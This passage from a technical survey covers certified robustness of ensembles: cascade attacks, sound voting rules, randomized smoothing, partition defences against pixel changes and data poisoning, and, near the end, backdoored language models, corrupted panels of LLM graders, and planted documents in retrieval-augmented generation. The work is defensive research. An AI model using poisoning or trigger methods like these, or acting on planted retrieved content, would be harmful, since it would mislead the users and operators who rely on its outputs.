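For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, the budget is 1 and the original input is at 0. The first member outputs "1" to the left of 0.5 and "7" to the right. At 0 it outputs "1" but cannot certify it, because its boundary is only 0.5 away. The second member outputs "7" everywhere nearby and certifies it, so the cascade outputs "7" with a certificate. If the attacker moves the input to −0.6, the first member is 1.1 from its boundary, so it certifies "1" and the cascade outputs "1". The second member still outputs "7", as its certificate guaranteed, but the cascade no longer uses that output.

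Mangal and colleagues turned this into an attack. They pick a member that disagrees with the cascade and search for a permitted change that lets this member certify its label while the earlier members fail to certify theirs. They also attack the last member, which can answer without a certificate. The table shows some of their results on the cascades that Wong and colleagues released.

| Images | Budget | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
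|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.3 | 58.0% | 65.5% | 9.7% |
| MNIST | $L_2$, 1.58 | 44.0% | 74.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

The attack found false certificates in all 15 cascades tested. The paper claims that the attacked cascade was almost always less robust than its best member, but its results show this for only seven of the 15, all on MNIST. A stronger attack might show the same for the other eight.

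They propose a voting rule that is sound. Each member reports a label and whether it can certify that label, and the label with the most votes wins. Let $c_j$ be the number of certified votes for label $j$, and $u$ the number of uncertified votes for any label. The ensemble certifies the winner $A$ only if

$$c_A > u + \max_{j\ne A} c_j$$

Certified members can't change their labels within the budget. The rule accounts for the possibility that all the uncertified ones switch to the runner-up. For the five members with radii from 0.1 to 0.9, the rule again certifies the vote for any budget below 0.4.

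Under this rule, the result depends heavily on which images each member can certify. Mangal and colleagues give an example with three members that are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 images. If 75 images have exactly two certified members each, the vote has a certified accuracy of 75%. In the least favourable case, all three members are certified on the same 25 images and only one is certified on each of the others, so the vote's certified accuracy is 25%. In practice, Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve on single networks with this rule.

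### Smoothing a vote with noise

Randomized smoothing doesn't require any analysis of the members. It adds random noise to the input many times and looks at how often the classifier gives each label. For any classifier $F$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(F(x+\epsilon)=c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

so $g$ outputs the label that $F$ is most likely to give under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Here $F$ can be a whole majority vote, in which all the members vote on the same noisy copy.

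Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top label has probability at least $p_A > 1/2$, no change with an $L_2$ size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the output of $g$. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.99, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

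The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most from a given change while still having probability $p_A$ on the original input. This turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the change. A change of size $r$ lowers its probability for the top label to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as $r$ is below $R$. No larger radius can be proved from $p_A$ alone.

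The members don't have to fail independently. If they all tend to fail on the same noisy copies, $p_A$ already reflects this, and the radius is smaller.

The guarantee is for the $L_2$ norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers a shift of about 5/255 in every pixel value, which is less than the usual $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on noisy images, since an ordinary network may never have seen similar ones. On ImageNet, their classifier labelled 67% of ordinary images correctly with noise of 0.25 and 44% with noise of 1.0.

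### One noisy draw or the most likely label

Liang and Samavi adapt this theorem to their vote of fifty networks, but they define the smoothed classifier as $g(x)=F^*(x+\epsilon)$, where $F^*$ is the vote and $\epsilon$ is a single noise draw. The theorem applies to the most likely output over all draws. The output from a single draw is random, so the guarantee they state can't hold for it.

With noise of 0.5 and $p_A = 0.99$, a single draw gives a different label 1% of the time without an attack. In the worst case, a change of size 0.5 raises this to about 9%, and a change of size 1.0 raises it to about 37%. Both changes are within the certified radius of 1.16.

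The mistake is easy to repair by running the vote on many noisy copies and returning the most common result. Cohen and colleagues do this with as few as 100 draws, and use Hung and Fithian's test to decide when to abstain. Here the noise draws are independent, as the test requires. On ImageNet with noise of 0.25, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000. Within the certified radius, an attacker can still cause abstentions by bringing the top two probabilities close together.

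### What 10,000 draws cost

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 draws to guess the top label. They then take 100,000 new draws and use the label's frequency to calculate a lower confidence limit for $p_A$. They set the limit so that the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of giving a false radius.

The limit lowers the radius slightly. If 9,900 of 10,000 draws give the top label, the 99.9% lower limit for $p_A$ is about 0.987, and the radius for noise of 0.5 falls from 1.16 to about 1.11.

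Liang and Samavi draw 10,000 noisy copies of each image and run every copy through all fifty networks, so one certificate takes 500,000 network evaluations, compared with 50 for an ordinary vote. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to run 100,000 noisy copies through a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. At that speed, 500,000 evaluations would take about 75 seconds per image, although Liang and Samavi's networks are much smaller and should run faster.

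They also accept a 5% chance of certifying a false radius, fifty times the chance Cohen and colleagues accept. Even so, the largest radius they can certify, reached when all 10,000 draws agree, is about 3.4 times the noise scale. That is about 1.7 on MNIST, where the noise scale is 0.5, but only 0.10 on CIFAR-10, where it is 0.03. If every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image shifts by the same amount, a radius of 0.10 covers a shift of less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

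The noise on CIFAR-10 is probably low because the networks were trained without noise, and such networks lose accuracy quickly as photographs get noisier. Noise was left out of training because it can make a network ignore changes that should alter the label.

### Why ensembles help smoothing

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) trains its networks with noise and can use $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10. It averages the members' logits instead of counting votes, but the theorem covers both methods.

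Noise makes the lead of the right label over the runner-up go up and down. Suppose there are two labels and one network's lead is normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The right label wins with probability $\Phi(\mu/s)$, so the certified radius is simply $\sigma\mu/s$. Averaging $k$ similar networks keeps the mean but multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

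where $\zeta$ is the correlation between the networks' responses to the noise. This is the reciprocal of the formula for effective independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty networks would have about 2.9 times the radius of one. If the average lead is negative, averaging makes the wrong label more certain instead.

For one CIFAR-10 image, Horváth and colleagues calculated that using fifty networks instead of one would raise the expected radius by 191%. Using the same computation to take fifty times as many noise draws for one network would raise it by only 28%, because extra draws improve the estimate of $p_A$ but can't increase $p_A$ itself.

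The gains over a whole test set were smaller. The table compares single networks with ensembles of ten on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with noise of 0.5. Consistency training and SmoothAdv are two more elaborate ways to prepare a network for smoothing.

| Training | Average certified radius, one network | Ten networks | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0, one network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.535 | 0.648 | 22.0% | 29.8% |
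| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 37.2% | 38.8% |

The average radius rose by 21% with the simplest training but only by 3% with SmoothAdv. Three to five members gave most of the improvement.

The members of each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. Voting alone is a poor defence for such networks, because attacks transfer easily between them. Smoothing can still benefit from the ensemble, because the members only have to respond somewhat differently to random noise, not resist different attacks.

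Horváth and colleagues also reduce the computation in two ways. When the user needs only a fixed radius, they start with 100 draws and continue to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only if the result is still unclear. A radius equal to the noise scale requires $p_A$ above 0.84, which 100 draws can establish if they all agree. A radius three times as large requires 0.9987, which takes more than 6,000 draws even if they all agree. They also run the five most accurate members first and skip the rest if those five agree.

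For ten networks and a radius equal to the noise scale, the two methods together made certification 67 times faster. Certifying the ensemble was then about seven times faster than certifying a single network in the standard way. At a radius of three times the noise scale, the speed-up was only 12-fold.

Skipping members is safe with smoothing. Smoothing measures the output of the whole procedure, including the decision to stop early, so the theorem applies to that procedure. Skipping members made cascades unsafe because a cascade reports the certificate of whichever member answers.

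### Votes over noisy weights

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) studies a different kind of majority vote, in which the voters are copies of one network with Gaussian noise added to the weights. Each copy also receives a noisy input, and the output is the most likely label over both kinds of noise.

Most smoothing results certify one input at a time. Jin and colleagues instead bound the expected error on new data when an attacker may change each input within its own certified radius. With high probability, this error is at most the training error, counted with a safety margin, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. That term also depends on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch an input.

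For the radius in their experiments, they use

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big)}$$

where $p_B$ is an upper limit on the runner-up's probability. With noise of 0.5, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, this gives about 0.90. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier itself to be random, so it also covers a vote over noisy weights, and it gives 1.16 for the same probabilities. The newer formula is valid, but it gives up almost a quarter of the radius.

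Jin and colleagues also used the analysis to develop a training method that keeps the spectral norms small by penalising correlations between the network's outputs under noise. In their tests, it added at most 3.3% to the training time and modestly increased the certified radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Certification still required a lot of computation, with 10,000 draws per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 100,000 on MNIST.

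## Ensembles in which an attacker can reach only some members

Suppose 25 networks vote on whether a building is on fire, and each network reads its own group of sensors. Eighteen vote "fire" and seven vote "no fire". An attacker who takes over five sensors can reach at most five networks. Even if all five switch from "fire" to "no fire", "fire" still wins by 13 votes to 12. With a sixth sensor, the attacker could reverse the result.

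In this design the half-gap rule becomes a proof, because the attacker's budget limits the number of broken members. The designer picks something that the attacker can change only in part, such as the input features or the training examples, and gives each member a separate slice of it. If one change can reach at most $s$ members and the vote gap is $g$, then $\ell$ changes can't alter the result as long as

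$$2s\ell < g$$

With separate slices, $s$ is 1. The proof assumes that every member the attacker reaches will vote for the runner-up, so even an attacker with complete white-box access can do no more damage than that. The proof also doesn't require the members to err independently. If they share mistakes, the gap is small on some inputs, and so is the certificate for those inputs.

### Separate input features

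When the members divide the input among themselves, the attacker is limited in how many features it can change (the $L_0$ norm of the change), but it can set those features to any values.

Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, used 25 voters to judge whether a printed character was italic. Each voter saw 16 or 17 of the 409 features. On 5,248 ordinary test characters, the vote was wrong about 6% of the time. They estimated the worst-case error for five altered features by also counting as errors the characters on which the right label led by ten votes or fewer, which raised the error rate to about 10%. They prove that the true worst-case error exceeds an estimate of this kind by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$, where $m$ is the number of test inputs. For this test, the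 margin is about two percentage points at 99% confidence.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) apply the same idea to neural networks in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*. For images, they assign pixels to the networks in rotation, so each network receives a sparse, evenly spaced set of pixels from across the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, this gave up to 15.6 percentage points more certified accuracy than random groups of pixels. In an ensemble of 115 networks, each one receives only about nine of the 1,024 pixels.

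An earlier method lets the subsets overlap. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, use a single network and show it 10,000 versions of the image, each with all but $k$ randomly chosen pixels blanked out. The most common label wins. An altered pixel appears in many of these versions, but only in a small share of them. If the attacker alters $\rho$ of the $d$ pixels, the share of subsets that contain at least one altered pixel is

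$$\Delta = 1-\binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

The right label keeps its majority if its share of the votes before the attack was above $\frac12+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the fraction of subsets that contain an altered pixel. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and subsets of $k=45$ pixels, at least one of eight altered pixels appears in about 38% of the subsets, so the right label needs more than 88% of the votes. With twelve altered pixels, the fraction rises to 51%, and no certificate is possible because the label would need more than 100% of the votes.

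Overlapping subsets have a small theoretical advantage over separate ones. A digit divides into 17 separate groups of about 45 pixels, and a unanimous vote of 17 members survives eight altered pixels. A unanimous vote over all subsets of 45 pixels survives eleven, because some of the altered pixels fall into the same subsets. Mesterharm and colleagues prove that no choice of subsets of that size does better. They also warn against using a fixed random sample of subsets, since an attacker who knows the sample can alter the features that appear in it most often. Levine and Feizi avoid this weakness by drawing new subsets for every image, but their certificate then holds only with a stated confidence, 95% in their tests.

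The table compares the methods by how many altered features each can certify for at least half of the test inputs. The Weather task is to predict a temperature to within 3°C, and the Ames task is to predict a house price to within 15%. For random subsets, the table includes both the original analysis and a later improvement by Jia and colleagues.

| Data | Features | Random subsets, original | Random subsets, improved | Separate features, majority vote | Separate features, run-off |
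|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| MNIST | 784 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Weather | 128 | 0 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Ames | 352 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |

A plain majority vote over separate features is thus slightly behind the improved random subsets on MNIST and slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. The run-off, a second round of voting described below, puts it ahead on both. The methods differ more in speed. Hammoudeh and Lowd certify a CIFAR-10 image in about 7 milliseconds, while random subsets take 5.4 seconds and need up to 100,000 runs of the network.

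Their certificate also covers tampering with the same features during training. This matters when each feature comes from a different supplier or sensor, because an attacker who controls one of them can falsify its feature in every training example as well as in the input. With 180 networks, they certified 41.0% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 25 pixel positions, even if the attacker had altered those positions in all 50,000 training images. The basic certificate doesn't cover false training labels, since every network learns from the same labels.

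None of these certificates helps against small changes to every pixel. An attacker who shifts each pixel value by 1/255 has altered all 1,024 pixels and reached all the networks, so a certificate for 13 pixels doesn't apply. The networks might still resist such a tiny shift, but the proof doesn't account for the size of a change. Processing the image before dividing it up can also break the separation between networks. Blurring, for example, spreads a change in one pixel to its neighbours, which belong to other networks. Mesterharm and colleagues recommend keeping features that are computed from one another in the same ensemble member.

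### Separate training data

A majority vote can protect against poisoned training data in much the same way. In PATE, described earlier, each person's record reaches only one teacher. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same separation to limit the effect of a poisoned example. It divides the training set into $k$ parts, trains one network on each, and lets the networks vote.

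An example's own content determines which part it goes into. For images, the part is given by the sum of the pixel values modulo $k$. If the examples were dealt out in order, an attacker could insert one image near the start and shift all the later images into different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so each part is sorted and its random seed is fixed. Otherwise a member's vote could change for reasons unrelated to its data.

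If label $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, its certificate is

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1\{c'<c\}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

This is the half-gap rule with an adjustment for ties, which go to the label with the lower number. An attacker who inserts or deletes up to $\bar\rho$ examples cannot change the output. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may be assigned to a different part.

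The table gives the results for different numbers of parts. The median certificate is the number of insertions and deletions that the vote provably survives on at least half of the test images.

| Images | Parts | Average member's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
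| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, a network trained on 50 digits is right 77% of the time, so 1,200 such networks can produce a very large lead. Certifying 448 changes requires a lead of at least 896 votes. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to learn from a few examples. Splitting the training set into more parts adds votes but makes each network less accurate, and beyond 50 parts the loss is greater than the gain. The nine changes certified on CIFAR-10 are less than 0.02% of the training set, which is little protection if an attacker can upload thousands of images.

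Members can safely share anything that the attacker can't change. If the attacker can alter only the labels, every member can learn general visual features from all the images without their labels, then use the labels from its own part of the data. With this method and 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 vote was right on 89.0% of images, and the median certificate was 392 flipped labels.

Partition aggregation also defends against backdoors, in which poisoned training examples train a network to give a chosen label whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. Every member receives the trigger, but only those trained on poisoned data have learned to respond to it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the necessary assumption that the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned data. Otherwise, an attacker could use an ordinary adversarial perturbation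 as the trigger and fool the clean members too.

It may be hard to do much better than partition aggregation against general poisoning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction requires $n$ clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. Training each member on $n$ examples would provide $N/n$ votes, so partition aggregation would come within a constant factor of this limit if its members used the learning method that needs the fewest examples. The conjecture remains unproved.

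### A second round of voting

A plain count ignores members that vote for neither of the top two labels. Suppose 50 members cast 20 votes for "cat", 16 for "dog" and two each for seven other labels. The gap is four, so the result survives only one switched vote. But the other 14 members also have logits for "cat" and "dog". If 12 of them score "cat" higher than "dog", a second round between the two labels gives "cat" a lead of 32 to 18, which survives six switches.

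*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) works out the certificate for this procedure. The attacker can win the second round, push "cat" out of the top two in the first round, or replace "dog" with a label that is easier to turn against "cat". The certificate is based on whichever option requires the fewest changes. In the example, the last two options would each take at least seven switches, so the result does survive six.

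On its own, the run-off raised the share of images certified at a given budget by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST and by up to about three points on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It needs no extra training. Accuracy on ordinary images drops slightly because members that do poorly on the top two labels now also vote between them.

Rezaei and colleagues combined the run-off with two refinements that need more computation. The first, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each example to train several members but increases the number of members in proportion. The other trains several networks on the same part of the data with different seeds and averages their logits to produce one vote. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images certified with 50 parts as the basis.

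| Method | Networks trained | Up to 5 changes | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused examples | 800 | 60.6% | 48.9% | 19.9% |
| Reused examples, run-off | 800 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| 16 networks per part, run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| 32 networks per part, run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The jump in the last row comes mostly from the stronger members, since the run-off alone added at most 3.7 points to this kind of ensemble on CIFAR-10. A jump that large may not be typical. On traffic signs, going from 16 to 32 networks per part added less than half a point at the same budget of 20 changes.

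### When one flipped label is not enough

The certificates so far assume that a single poisoned example can make a member vote for any label. This may be realistic for a network trained on 50 examples, but one false label will usually have little effect on a network trained on 5,000. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with an analysis of each member. They call the analysis white-box because the defender uses full knowledge of the members, but it doesn't require the attacker to know any less.

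Suppose eleven members choose between two classes and the vote is 8–3. The attacker has to switch three members, so the ordinary certificate is two flipped labels. Suppose the defender has also calculated that the three easiest members to switch would need 5, 10 and 16 flipped labels. The attacker needs 31 in total, so the certificate rises from 2 to 30.

With more than two labels, the attacker can switch a member either to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two, or to a third label, which narrows it by one but may need fewer flips. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is a form of the knapsack problem, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues show how to solve it in time that grows with the square of the number of members.

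The new certificates weaken the case for using many members. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flipped labels with ten members and 173 with a thousand members of the same kind. On MNIST, the median was 356 with twelve members and 82 with 1,200. Each member of a very large ensemble has so little data that one flipped label is enough to change its vote, so the analysis gives the same result as the ordinary certificate.

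Levine and Feizi had already reported a higher median on CIFAR-10, 392 flipped labels, using a thousand members with a different kind of classifier. That median covered all test images, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only images that the ensemble classifies correctly, which tends to raise the median. Their results are better evidence of how the number of parts affects one kind of member.

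They also found that a single model trained on all the data often had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble that divided the data among such models. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a single model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy when the best ensemble, with the same number of flipped labels, had none. For some models, dividing the data may therefore reduce robustness to flipped labels. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and an ordinary network's outputs can differ from those of its infinitely wide counterpart. They also cover only flipped labels, while the original partition certificates cover inserted and deleted images too.

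### Tampered members

An attacker who alters the weights of three networks out of eleven can turn a 9–2 vote into 6–5 at worst, so the result stands. This count is exact only if the tampering can't spread, and several things that members commonly share would let it spread:

- **Data.** A poisoned example that appears in every member's training set can plant the same trigger in all of them.
- **Starting weights.** Engineers often adapt several networks from one pre-trained model, and each of them may inherit a trigger hidden in it.
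- **Supplier.** A company that provides six of eleven networks controls a majority, however different the networks look.
- **Machine.** An intruder on a server that stores all eleven networks can alter all of them, or simply alter the program that counts the votes.

The attacker may also combine tampering with a crafted input. One image can carry both a trigger for the three tampered networks and a perturbation meant to fool the other eight. Isolating the weights of those eight networks does not prevent this.

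Once an attacker controls a majority of the members, a better way of counting votes cannot help by itself. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies panels of language models that grade text, puts the exact limit at one half. A corrupted majority can imitate any pattern of honest verdicts, so the verdicts alone cannot show which side is right.

Published tests usually tamper with members through their training data rather than by editing weights directly. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) trained language models on separate parts of a dataset and had them vote on each token, a word or piece of a word. Backdoor attacks succeeded 40% to 48% of the time without this defence and less than 6% of the time with it. This result applies to attackers who poison the data split among the members. If the members all start from one pre-trained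 model, the guarantee does not cover a trigger already in that model.

Their certificates also distinguish between changing the output and forcing a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 members cast ten votes for one harmless token, nine for another and one for a harmful token. Switching one vote can change which harmless token wins. To make the harmful token win outright, the attacker must switch seven votes, taking some from each of the two leading tokens. For a language model that can send payments, the larger number is probably more useful, since many changes of wording are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of tool calls against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the training data.

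### Separate sources for language models

Many systems give a language model documents to read before it answers, and an attacker may be able to plant some of those documents. If the model reads them all together, one planted document can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) divides the documents into groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so a planted document reaches only one of these answers. The system then combines the answers, either by collecting the keywords that appear most often or by merging the groups' predictions for each next token.

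*PRA-RAG* (2026) instead forms every possible group of a fixed size, so the groups overlap. It represents each group as a point in space and selects one that is central among most of the others. The arithmetic is similar to that for random pixel subsets. With ten documents and groups of three, one planted document leaves 84 of the 120 groups clean, while two leave 56, slightly less than half.

In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026), an agent may act on a value, such as a payment amount, only if enough sources confirm it. In tests of the counting rule without a language model, the system abstained when one of three sources was corrupted, but still certified the correct value when one of five was. This matches the half-gap rule, because one more switch could reverse a 2–1 vote but not a 4–1 vote.

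The guarantee depended on knowing where each vote came from. Without authentication, an attacker could add invented sources, and without a rule for counting each domain separately, one corrupted source could count as several. Any system that counts web pages has the same weakness, since one person can publish the same false claim on twenty sites. Reading the groups separately also does not protect against a fault in the language model itself, because the same model reads every group.

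### What separation costs

An ordinary ResNet18 labels about 93% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Together, the 115 networks that each see nine pixels reach 62.4%, and the 50 networks that divide the training images reach 70.2%. The operator can improve accuracy by accepting a smaller certificate. The accuracy of Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble rises to 75.0% when it certifies ten altered pixels instead of 13.

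Training often takes less computation than the number of networks suggests, because each network trains on little data. Levine and Feizi needed about 20 seconds for each of their 1,200 MNIST networks, roughly six and a half hours on one graphics processor, and the networks can train in parallel. Running the ensemble is the more lasting computational burden, because every member has to process every input and, in language models, every token. Ghitu and Wicker describe the resulting delay as an open problem. Training only part of each model reduces the delay considerably but weakens the guarantee.

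Some tasks can't be divided among members that each see only a small share of the features. Suppose the right label depends on three particular features out of 1,000, and no other feature carries the same information. A member needs all three to answer reliably. Mesterharm and colleagues calculate that randomly chosen subsets would have to contain more than 793 features each for half of them to include all three. Altering a single feature would then affect the input of about 79% of the members, far more than a majority vote can tolerate.

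Real data often has more redundancy than this, but not always enough. With census data, Mesterharm and colleagues could use only three members, because the error rate on unaltered inputs rose quickly with more members. On a forest-survey dataset with 54 features, dividing the features among members helped when one or two features were altered. With three or more altered, every method they tried did worse than always predicting the most common type of forest.
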